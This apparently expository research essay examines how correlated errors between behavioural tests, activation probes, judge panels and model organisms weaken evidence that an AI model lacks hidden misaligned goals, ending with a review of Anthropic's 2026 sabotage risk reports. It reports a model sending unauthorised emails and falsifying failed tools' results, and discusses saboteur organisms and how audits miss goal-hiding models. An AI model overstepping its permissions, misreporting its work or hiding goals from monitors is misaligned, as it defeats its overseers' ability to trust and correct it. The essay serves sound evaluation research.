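Context evidence can share a new test's errors even though it comes from a different model, which may make it look more independent than a second test. A developer is likely to reuse much of the training data, the methods and the judge from one model to the next. Suppose a model and its predecessor both deceive in 10% of cases, and the same judge misses half of the deceptions by each. The predecessor's record and the new test then both give an estimate of 5%. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 3 points and their errors are treated as independent, the weighted average is 5% with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and the true rate is more than two standard deviations away.

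Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, provide some evidence that models inherit errors from a common pipeline. They trained two judges from the same Qwen model by the same method, changing only the random seed. The judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge raised a panel's effective number of judges by just 0.11. A successor usually differs from its predecessor by much more than a seed, so their errors may be less similar than those of the two judges.

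Detectors of AI-written text show a similar pattern. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared Pangram's open detector with an unrelated one, Binoculars-Falcon. Of 1.77 million pages written by people, both detectors wrongly flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. On a benchmark of AI-written text, however, their misses had a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.43 for two Pangram detectors. Detectors with independent false alarms can therefore still have correlated misses, and sharing a developer seems to increase the overlap.

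### Outputs and probes across models

The most relevant large study, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tests whether reading models' activations gives more independent mistakes than reading their answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used 15 open-weight models from five families and five datasets of true and false claims. They recorded the probability each model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether each claim was true. They also trained linear probes to classify the same claims from final-layer activations.

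They then paired the models and counted *false agreements*, in which both models accept the same false claim. The rate of false agreements is the overlap expected from independent errors plus the extra overlap from correlation, as it is when two tools miss the same models.

Left to themselves, the models said "Yes" so often that false agreement reached 30.2%. Gorbett and colleagues therefore adjusted the threshold for the answers so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did. With probes based on the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, the results were:

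| | Model answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Extra overlap from correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Error correlation | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes being more accurate. Their errors were about as correlated as the answers' errors, and clearly more correlated, by 0.12, when the probes were trained by logistic regression. Disagreements between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors, because both probes made the other 60% or so.

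Some of this correlation came from training both probes on the same claims. Training them on separate halves of the data lowered it by 0.043 for the logistic probes and hardly changed it for the averaging probes. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation for the averaging probes from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For the logistic probes, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring the overlap is much more reliable than choosing a partner by its family.

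The comparison favours probes in one respect, because they were trained on labelled claims while the models answered without any training on the task. It also compares one model's answers with another's, and one model's probes with another's, whereas an evaluator wants to compare a model's answers with a probe of that same model.

### Panels of judges

Behavioural tests often use several language models to judge the same transcripts, so the judges' errors affect the results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges.

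The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli found that differences in question difficulty, which can make any group of judges fail together, explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, with difficulty measured by how much people disagreed.

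Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 in their main panel of ten judges, which made it worth about 3.5 independent ones. The ten were five small open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt. The researchers also tested stronger models by asking which of two responses people would prefer. On the same 400 pairs of responses, the results were:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
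|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 |

The highest correlation was among judges from three different companies. This counts against the simple argument that errors are correlated only because models share a training run or developer. The companies may well use similar data and methods, or strong models may fail on the same unusual cases, but Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause. When they trained three of the open-weight models with a common reinforcement-learning method, the average correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, so that kind of training does not seem to explain the correlation.

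These results show that changing judges has limited benefits. Contreras did not let judges rate models from their own provider, which guards against favouritism but not against errors that judges from different providers share.

### A habit that looks like a trait

The judges' errors show that models make similar mistakes about the world. Questionnaires reveal a different problem, in which a habit of answering passes for the disposition itself. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire. Some items express the trait ("I worry about things") and others its opposite ("I keep my cool"). On a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, they estimate

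trait = 3 + ½(average on direct items − average on reversed items)

bias = ½(average on direct items + average on reversed items) − 3

A model that answers 4 to everything has a trait score of 3 and a bias of +1, meaning that it tends to agree with statements regardless of their content. In almost 21,000 people, average answers to items worded for a trait and items worded against it were strongly negatively correlated (−0.69 to −0.82), as they should be. Across models, the correlations were positive (0.61 to 0.81). Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to the tendency to agree, compared with 9–16% between people.

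Two questionnaires with only direct items would both include the full bias, so their errors would be almost perfectly correlated, apart from noise. Suppose the bias accounts for 85% of the variation in each score and the trait for 15%. The questionnaires would rank the models similarly on worry, but most of that similarity would come from differences in how readily the models say yes. If one questionnaire were direct and the other reversed, their errors would have opposite signs, and averaging the two scores on the trait's scale would remove the bias.

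The same thing can happen in a behavioural task if the risky option always has the same label, since a model may prefer the label "B". It could presumably also affect a probe that takes a model's questionnaire answers as labels, though Meyer and colleagues did not test this. The ten proprietary models in their sample were less biased than the open ones but still more biased than the average person. An evaluator of a frontier model should therefore expect a smaller effect than 81–90%, but can't assume there is none.

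### Errors that a probe caught

Some evidence suggests that a probe can catch errors that a model's outputs hide. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to calculate figures from company filings. Wang sampled eight more answers to each question and called the original answer confident if all eight agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

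Repeating the question does not help detect errors in these cases, because the model gives the same answer each time. Wang trained linear probes to predict whether an answer was correct. On the confident answers, the probes had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.77. The best signals from the output, such as the probability of the answer's tokens or the model's own judgement of whether the answer was true, reached 0.55 to 0.63.

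For Qwen3-8B, one of the models, reviewing the 20% of answers that the probe ranked as most suspect would find 45% of the errors, compared with 37% if the model's own verdict were used to choose the same share. About 30% of the answers were wrong, so these figures imply that being selected for review has a likelihood ratio of about 4.9 with the probe and 2.9 with the model's verdict.

The probes' advantage is smaller than the gap from 0.5 suggests. In a pilot, a probe on a randomly initialised model, which had learned nothing about finance, reached about 0.63 by picking up surface features of the text. Scores also fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when a probe trained on one set of financial questions was used on the other. Even so, the result shows that a model's activations can contain further evidence when its outputs are unanimous.

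Wang's finance tasks avoid several of the sources of shared error that an evaluator looking for a hidden goal usually faces. The labels came from comparing each answer with a known figure, so neither the model's own outputs nor a language-model judge determined what counted as an error. The models also had no obvious reason to calculate differently when they suspected a test.

### The measurement that is missing

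As of December 2026, no published study seems to have measured how strongly the errors of a behavioural test and a probe correlate when both assess the same model's disposition. The available figures come mostly from comparisons between models and concern facts, judges' verdicts or questionnaire answers.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) compared a probe with the answers of the same model in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. They showed Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, six names, each paired with a task, then asked which task went with one of the names. Early in training, the model was wrong in 330 of 400 trials, and the probe was also wrong in 255 of those (77%). At the end, the model was wrong in 272 trials, and the probe was also wrong in only 47 of those (17%). Much of this fall is probably due to the probe becoming more accurate. Calculating a correlation would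 also require the probe's error rate on the trials that the model got right. But these results show that the overlap between a model's errors and a probe's can change a great deal during one training run.

*Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, 2026) comes closer to measuring the correlation for a disposition. Shin collected 720 replies, half of them from models prompted to show a trait such as sycophancy. A frontier model judged each reply from its text, and a linear classifier judged it from the activations of a small auditing model that read the same text. Over all the replies, the errors of the frontier model and the classifier correlated at 0.097.

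That figure mixes replies that showed the trait with replies that didn't, but Shin's other results make it possible to separate them. The trait appeared in 225 replies, of which the judge missed 64, the classifier missed 74, and both missed 27. Independent errors would give about 21 shared misses, so the misses correlate at about 0.12. On the other 495 replies, the judge raised only two false alarms, and the classifier raised neither of those.

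This is encouraging, but the auditor and the model under test are different models with separate training histories. A shared training history is the feature most likely to link a test's errors to a probe's, and it is absent here. The labels also came from another automatic judge, whose mistakes could distort the correlation.

Researchers may already have the data for a better estimate. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran their probe and several text-based monitors on the same steps of simulated computer tasks. At a 1% false-alarm rate on harmless steps, the probe caught more sabotage than any of the monitors. That comparison ranks the detectors but doesn't show whether the probe missed the same steps as the monitors.

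## How to measure the correlation and allow for it

An evaluator needs models with known dispositions, usually model organisms, to measure how often a behavioural test and a probe make the same mistakes. If there are too few of these, some methods give partial information about shared errors from models whose dispositions are unknown. The evaluator can also work out how much the conclusion depends on the correlation between errors, and choose cues that are less likely to fail together.

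### A panel of model organisms

The evaluator collects model organisms that have the disposition and comparable models that lack it, fixes the thresholds, and runs the test and the probe on every model. They then correlate the test's errors with the probe's errors within each group, to keep misses separate from false alarms.

If the cues give numbers, each error is the score minus the true rate θ. The people who built an organism know that it deceives but may not know how often. They can estimate θ from a very large number of runs, preferably scored by people or checked against tool logs. If the test's own judge scored those runs, its mistakes would affect both the score and the estimate of θ, and would cancel out of the measured error.

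Small panels give very rough estimates of the correlation. With ten organisms, a measured correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.31 to 0.82. With 43, the interval still runs from 0.11 to 0.63.

If the cues say only "clean" or "flagged", the evaluator counts the organisms that both cues miss. In the earlier example, the test misses 20% of models with the disposition and the probe misses 10%. Both miss 2% if the errors are independent, and 6.8% if the misses correlate at 0.4. When the true rate of joint misses is q, the chance of seeing none among n organisms is

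(1 − q)ⁿ

If the joint miss rate q is 6.8%, the probability of finding no joint miss in n organisms falls below 5% at n = 43. An evaluator who tests 43 organisms and finds none can therefore exclude a rate of 6.8% with 95% confidence.

A panel of 43 organisms is risky, though, because even if the errors are independent, there is a 58% chance of at least one joint miss. A single joint miss raises the upper limit on the joint miss rate to 10.6%. That limit is useless, because the two cues cannot both miss more models than the probe misses alone. To have an 80% chance of excluding a joint miss rate of 6.8% when the errors are independent, the evaluator needs about 112 organisms, and can then tolerate up to three joint misses.

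Measuring the correlation between false alarms requires a separate panel of models without the disposition. If each cue wrongly flags 10% of these models, both cues will flag 1% of them if the errors are independent and 4.6% if the errors have a correlation of 0.4. Ruling out the 4.6% rate takes 64 such models, with none flagged by both cues.

If the probe is easier to run than the test, the evaluator can save work by running the probe on every organism and the test only on those the probe misses, since an organism that the probe catches can't be a joint miss. The test should catch 80% of the organisms the probe misses if the errors are independent, but only 32% if the misses correlate at 0.4. If the test caught all of the first three, that would be enough to exclude a correlation of 0.4, provided the assumed miss rates are right. The evaluator would still need about 30 organisms to find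 three that the probe misses.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Real panels have often been much smaller than this. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three that they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic and two benign ones for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to review the results.

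The researcher identified all five correctly, with over 97% confidence that the saboteurs were trying to sabotage the company and under 50% for the benign models. But an audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so the lower 95% bound on the catch rate is only 37%. By the same reasoning, clearing two benign models out of two puts the upper 95% bound on the false-alarm rate at 78%.

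The study provides no evidence about correlated misses. The audit missed no saboteur, so there were no misses that a second cue could have shared or corrected, and the auditor did not use a probe.

The automated agent did worse by itself. Its summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had correctly flagged most of the incriminating transcripts, but they were lost among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The agent and the researcher are not independent cues, because the researcher was reading the agent's transcripts, and both would have missed a saboteur that behaved well in all of them.

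All five models also came from the same base model, and all three saboteurs learned by imitating transcripts that the base model had written under instructions to commit sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, and suspect that some of the agent's methods, such as writing the start of a model's reply for it, may work only on models made in roughly this way.

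### Organisms made by one recipe

AuditBench has 56 organisms, which is nominally enough, but they cover only 14 behaviours, each trained into the same base model in four ways. If the misses on the four versions of a behaviour correlate at 0.5, the 56 organisms provide about as much information as 22 independent ones. Sheshadri and colleagues also used 12 of the organisms to develop their auditing tools. Of the other 44, only 32 have behaviours that were not used in development.

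The benchmark is useful for measuring false alarms because each organism was given only one of the behaviours, so it can usually serve as a negative case for the other 13. These negatives went through the same kind of training as the positives, so a probe can't separate the two merely by detecting fine-tuning.

A larger panel of model organisms doesn't help if their training recipe is unrepresentative. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 organisms from two small base models, using seven training methods to instil three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They tuned the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but methods for reading the quirk from the activations still succeeded far more often on some organisms than on others. The ranking of training methods by this success rate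 also differed between quirks.

Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, at least for the one quirk the researchers checked, so the variation was mostly not due to chance. Copying a quirk into a different base model made a large difference. The researchers trained a "student" on an organism's answers, then read the student's activations with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original organisms but only 16.3% of the time in the students, although the students showed the quirk about as often.

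A model organism's training recipe can also create the correlation the evaluator is trying to measure. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examines organisms with planted racial or gender bias in clinical tasks. The organisms with racial bias revealed more about it when they were more accurate on their task, both in a readout of their activations (a correlation of 0.49) and in their written reasoning (0.34). If accuracy were the only link, the readout and the reasoning would correlate at about 0.17. The pattern did not hold for gender bias.

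An evaluator should therefore use several recipes and report the error correlation for each, along with how often the organisms show the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues recommend including students of trained organisms, which take few resources to make and are hard to read. They also mixed quirks into a model's ordinary post-training data, which is probably closer to how a disposition arises naturally. The resulting organisms were often among the hardest to read. If natural dispositions are hard for both the test and the probe to detect, both will miss them more often than an evaluator would estimate from a panel of easy organisms.

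### Comparing several traits at once

When an evaluator has scores for many models but doesn't know any model's true disposition, the agreement between a test and a probe reflects both the disposition and the errors they share. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed separating the two by measuring several traits, each with several methods, and comparing the correlations.

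One of their examples is a 1934 study of schoolchildren, in which classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Most of the 0.74 probably came from using classmates' ratings for both traits rather than a link between the two traits, since children may give classmates they like high ratings on everything.

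An evaluator might measure two traits, deception and flattery, with two methods, a behavioural test and a probe. Suppose that, across many models, the deception test correlates at 0.60 with the deception probe and at 0.25 with the flattery probe. If deception and flattery are unrelated, the 0.25 must come from something the two methods share, and the remaining 0.35 is specific to deception.

The traits may well be related, however, in which case some of the 0.25 reflects that relationship. Campbell and Fiske concede that when methods are not independent, perhaps the most one can hope for is evidence of "relative validity", meaning agreement about a trait beyond what the shared method explains. The 0.35 may not all come from the disposition either. If the judge misses evasive answers, and its verdicts are also used to label the deception probe's training data, the shared error affects only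 the deception scores and so looks just like the trait.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they estimated how well a shared concept and a shared score format predict the correlation between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they reduced format to two categories, scored by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

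Benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated weakly too. Desai and colleagues caution that a concept such as bias may have several parts, so a weak correlation doesn't show that the benchmarks are badly made. None of their benchmarks used a probe, but the result is a reason to be careful when comparing two cues that depend on the same judge.

When every score comes from the same model, the matrix is even harder to interpret. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had models play personas, describe their own traits, and then act in two kinds of task. Measurements of the same trait agreed more closely than measurements of different traits in 63–75% of comparisons. The researchers say this check can't show how much of the agreement came from the persona and how much from the style of the model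 playing it.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

Medical researchers often have to assess diagnostic tests when no test is certain to be right. They can use a *latent-class model*, which treats each patient's true state as hidden and estimates the prevalence and error rates that best fit how often each combination of results occurs.

A test and a probe have four possible combinations of results. Since the total is fixed, only three of the four counts are independent, too few to estimate five unknowns: the prevalence, two hit rates and two false-alarm rates. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* shows that a third independent test would give seven counts for seven unknowns. The evaluator could also apply the same test and probe to a second population, which gives six counts for six unknowns. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological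 Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions behind the two-population approach: the populations must differ in prevalence, each test must have the same error rates in both, and the errors must be conditionally independent.

The last assumption is the one in doubt here, and the results of a test and a probe can't settle it. Suppose they each judge the same 1,000 transcripts. Both flag 100, each flags another 80 that the other clears, and both clear 740. Two quite different explanations fit these counts exactly:

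| | Independent errors | Correlated misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcripts | 200 | 400 |
| Share of them each cue catches | 70% | 45% |
| False-alarm rate of each cue | 5% | 0% |
| Correlation between misses | 0 | 0.19 |
| Deceptive transcripts both cues clear | 18 | 140 |

A fairly small correlation doubles the estimated number of deceptive transcripts and multiplies the number that slip past both cues by almost eight.

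Allowing for correlation adds two unknowns, one for misses and one for false alarms. With two cues, adding more populations can't supply the missing information, because each is a different mixture of the same two groups. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, describe the same general problem, where adding a dependence term leaves too little information for a unique estimate.

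More cues help, but they don't reliably show which ones are correlated. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. They fitted a model that assumed independence and applied a standard check for pairs of tests that didn't fit. The check identified the correlated pair 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the other two tests 65% of the time. The model also typically overestimated the share of sick patients that the correlated tests catch by about 9 percentage points, presumably because agreement between tests counts as evidence that they are right when they are assumed to be independent.

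Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, 2023) reanalysed results from five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients. The estimated share of infections that a laboratory culture detects ranged from 60% to 74%, depending on which of the other tests' errors they allowed to correlate. They recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers aren't sure it exists, because doing so usually reduces precision only slightly.

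That advice requires several tests, including one that the researchers can treat as independent of the rest. An evaluator might use human investigations of real incidents as the independent test. With just a test and a probe, the evaluator can produce only a set of estimates, one for each assumed correlation.

### Contradictions as evidence of shared error

Gorbett and colleagues offer a method that needs neither known answers nor an assumption about dependence. They pair each claim with its complement, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", so that exactly one of the two is true. A model or probe that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake, even if we don't know which claim is true. The rate at which this happens is the *consistency floor*, a lower bound on their shared error.

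In their example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those pairs, both models also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other 4, both reject the true claim. These verdicts are consistent, so without labels they look the same as two correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no better lower bound is possible without further assumptions.

The floor is weakest for detectors that rarely accept both claims in a pair. For model answers, it accounted for 71–98% of the shared errors, partly because the models said "yes" so readily. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, it accounted for only 5–39% on the three harder datasets. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe for knowing falsehoods often subtracts its score for one answer from its score for the opposite answer. When it does, it can never accept both, so its floor would be zero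 however often it was wrong.

An evaluator could apply the method by asking a judge and a probe, separately, whether an agent's report was accurate and whether it was inaccurate. A floor well above zero would prove that the judge and the probe share errors, but a floor of zero would not show that their errors are independent.

Alternatively, the evaluator can have people label some transcripts. If they read 300 randomly chosen transcripts that both cues cleared and find no deception, the evaluator can be 95% confident that deception occurs in at most 1% of such transcripts, assuming the readers would recognise it. Gorbett and colleagues also took the claims that both probes accepted and ranked them by how close their scores were to the threshold. The ranking had an AUROC of 0.77 for finding shared errors on familiar data, so it could help readers decide what to check first.

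### Reporting a range

Most evaluators will end up with a range of plausible correlations. The correlations that researchers have measured between related cues suggest trying values from 0 to about 0.6. It is also worth calculating the worst case, which requires no estimate of the correlation. If two cues have miss rates m₁ and m₂, the *Fréchet bounds* limit the share that both miss:

max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1) ≤ share missed by both ≤ min(m₁, m₂)

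At the upper bound, the test misses every model that the better cue, here the probe, misses. With miss rates of 20% and 10%, the joint miss rate can therefore be anything from 0 to 10%. The same bounds apply to false alarms. Starting again from a 5% probability of the disposition, and using the same false-alarm rate of 10% for each cue, the results are:

| Correlation of both misses and false alarms | Probability after two clean results | Probability after two flags |
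|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 0.28% | 58% |
| 0.4 | 0.42% | 47% |
| Worst case | 0.65% | 27% |

In the column for two clean results, the worst case combines the most joint misses with the fewest joint false alarms. In the column for two flags, it is the reverse.

Whether the range matters depends on the decision. If a developer will release a model whenever the probability of a hidden goal is below 1%, two clean results are enough even in the worst case, and measuring the correlation would waste money. If the limit is 0.3%, the decision changes at a correlation of a little over 0.2, and a larger panel may be worth its cost. For two flags, the range is so wide that reporting only the 79% would seriously mislead whoever had to act on it.

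For an estimated rate, the evaluator can recalculate the weighted average at each correlation. If the weights are fixed and positive, the standard deviation of the estimate can't exceed the weighted average of the separate standard deviations, whatever the correlation. With weights of 0.69 and 0.31 on cues with standard deviations of 10 and 15 points, the limit is 11.5 points, compared with 8.3 if the cues are independent.

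These ranges assume that the miss and false-alarm rates are known. If the rates are estimates from a small panel, the evaluator should vary them too, which will make the worst case worse.

### Making the cues less dependent

An evaluator can also try to reduce the correlation. In the running example, cutting it from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the joint miss rate from 6.8% to 4.4%. Halving the test's own miss rate instead would lower the joint rate to 4.6%. A less correlated test is therefore worth using even if it is somewhat less accurate. But if it missed 40% of deceptive models, the joint miss rate would be 6.9%, no better than the original 6.8%.

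The source of the labels is often the easiest thing to change. If people or tool logs supply the probe's labels while a language model scores the test, the language model's mistakes no longer affect both the probe and the test. Using a different language model for the labels may not be enough. Contreras found that models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language-model judges but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same answers. With 25 models, this difference is suggestive rather than conclusive. New labels also don't help if the probe and the test share a poor definition of deception, or if a property of the model disturbs both.

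If a developer uses a test to choose between versions of a model, the evaluator should train the probe and set its threshold before that choice, so that the answers that got a version selected don't also become the probe's training data. The probe may still read too low on the selected version if the probe's errors correlate with the test's. It may also stop working after the model is trained further, and the evaluator then has to refit it using labels that don't come from the test.

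The developer can avoid much of the selection problem by reserving some tests and never using them to choose a version. The released version's score on the reserved tests then won't include the luck that got it selected, unless those tests closely resemble the ones used for selection. The formatting experiments by Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reserved tests should differ from the others in form as well as wording. Reserved tests don't solve the problem of a model that recognises tests in general, and they stop being independent once their results influence a release.

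Experiments that change a model's activations, with changes to unrelated patterns as a control, can show whether a probe reading is related to behaviour. But a judge still has to score the resulting behaviour and can still make errors, and the intervention can add others. When Sheshadri and colleagues strengthened a pattern associated with honesty, models often confessed to misalignment they did not have. Giving the AI investigator this tool lowered its success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Running the same intervention on models without the disposition would show how often it produces false confessions.

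Outside evaluators can bring their own prompts, definitions and judges, and they don't share the developer's interest in a good result. But they still examine the same model with the same training history, and they may well choose their judges from the same few frontier models. An outside team would probably add more by reading transcripts closely than by repeating the developer's automated audit. In Treutlein and colleagues' study, a person reading individual transcripts found the two saboteurs that the summary scores had missed.

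## How one developer pools its evidence: Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

Anthropic publishes regular reports on how likely its Claude models are to cause a catastrophe. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), put the risk of sabotage by deployed models at "very low, but not fully negligible". In each report, the company combines tests, internal readings and contextual evidence into a verbal verdict like this one, without weighting them numerically.

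### A prior, a result and a miss rate

The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. In the section on sabotage, Anthropic asks whether the model has dangerous coherent misaligned goals. These are goals that a model pursues across a wide range of ordinary interactions and that could lead it to commit a potentially catastrophic act of sabotage. Anthropic makes three main claims about them:

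- Any model that it trains by its current methods is relatively unlikely to have such goals.
- Its alignment assessment found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6. The assessment drew on simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of internal and pilot use, and outside tests.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from that assessment.

Anthropic states that none of these claims alone rules out such goals, but that together they make the chance of them very low. After also accounting for its safeguards, it rates the overall risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible".

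The three claims are parts of a single use of Bayes' rule rather than separate cues. The claim about training supplies the prior, and the clean assessment is the observed result. The claim about hiding supplies the miss rate, which is how often a model with such goals would still get a clean assessment.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prior is 10% and that a model without such goals always gets a clean assessment. A clean assessment then lowers the probability to 0.6% if 5% of models with such goals could hide them, but only to 5.3% if half could.

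Anthropic supports the prior with three arguments. First, it expects that people would have noticed warning signs if widely used predecessors such as Claude Opus 4.5 had been pursuing misaligned goals. Second, it argues that its training does little to reward power-seeking. To check this, it had Opus 4.5 read the code for each training environment and score the incentives for power-seeking from 0 to 100. No score exceeded 18, though the grader failed on a few environments. Third, Anthropic's researchers had found it hard to build model organisms with coherent hidden goals. They needed heavy-handed training to instil one such goal, and further training to stop the model from readily revealing it.

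The assessment did find that Opus 4.6 sometimes misbehaved, by sending unauthorised emails to complete a task or falsifying the results of tools that had failed. Anthropic attributes most of this misbehaviour to overeagerness and sees no sign that a hidden goal caused it. It also reports that Vending-Bench 2, a test not designed to measure alignment, brought out mildly concerning behaviour that the core assessment had not led it to expect. This is weak evidence about hidden goals, but it suggests that the assessment can miss concerning behaviour.

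### METR's review

METR, the outside evaluator, reviewed a stand-alone version of the sabotage section. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, and that the assessment found no evidence of dangerous goals. It mostly agrees with the claim about training, and gives a rating of "Uncertain" on whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals.

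METR mainly disagrees with Anthropic about the assessment's sensitivity. It objects that Anthropic relied on artificial scenarios without analysing in depth how evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour in them, and cheema later made the same complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2. METR also points to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment missed, and infers that it may have missed more.

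METR also criticises Anthropic for never saying how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would have counted as evidence of dangerous goals. The likelihood ratio depends on this. If Anthropic would have drawn the same conclusion from any result it was likely to get, readers can't tell from the conclusion which result it got.

METR has doubts about the prior too. Anthropic's argument about training incentives mostly concerns reinforcement learning, but misalignment could also arise in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. After seeing private information about the changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, METR thought the changes were too large for the older model's behaviour to offer strong reassurance about the newer one.

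Despite these doubts, METR accepted the overall verdict, partly because of evidence from outside the report. By the time of the review, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability. METR says it would otherwise have been less confident.

Public use is a fairly independent cue, because users bring their own prompts and Anthropic's judges don't decide what counts as an incident. But a model that could hide a goal during tests might also hide it from users. Anthropic accepts that a misaligned model could in principle avoid suspicion for many months, but thinks this very unlikely without intermediate failures that would have given some warning. Evidence from public use also comes too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model.

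### Four lines of evidence in August

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Anthropic now divides the risk by type of misalignment. For each type, it multiplies the probability of the misalignment by the expected harm and by the fraction of that harm its safeguards would fail to prevent. It mostly gives these values in words rather than numbers.

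The type closest to February's hidden goals is *unknown severe pervasive misalignment*. Here "pervasive" means that the misalignment occurs across a broad range of inputs, "severe" that it could contribute to one of the catastrophes the report covers, and "unknown" that Anthropic has no particular reason to think it exists. Anthropic concludes that such misalignment is very unlikely, on the basis of four lines of evidence:

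| Line of evidence | How likely Anthropic considers the misalignment | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Claude models | Unlikely | Tests, monitoring and use of those models |
| Adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely | Attempts to train misaligned models on purpose |
| The training of these two models | Somewhat unlikely | Reviews of the training process |
| Alignment assessment | Unlikely | Tests and monitoring of these two models |

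The combined verdict is stronger than any of the four separate ones, which is reasonable only if the four lines of evidence are at least partly independent. If they would all mislead Anthropic in the same cases, together they would justify nothing stronger than "unlikely".

The separate verdicts are also hard to combine because they describe probabilities rather than likelihood ratios. If Anthropic thought such misalignment unlikely both before and after considering its earlier models, the evidence from those models may not have changed its estimate.

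### An illustration with numbers

These numbers are invented and not Anthropic's. Suppose the probability of misalignment is 10% before considering any of the four lines of evidence, and that each line has a likelihood ratio of 1/4.

If the lines of evidence are independent, the combined ratio is (1/4)⁴, or 1/256. The odds fall from 1/9 to 1/2,304, a probability of 0.04%. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the earlier correction divides the logarithm of the combined ratio by 1 + 3 × 0.5, or 2.5. The combined ratio is then about 1/9 and the probability is 1.2%, nearly 28 times as high as in the independent case.

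| Error correlation | Effective number of lines | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1/256 | 0.04% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 1/32 | 0.35% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1/9.2 | 1.2% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1/5.1 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 2.7% |

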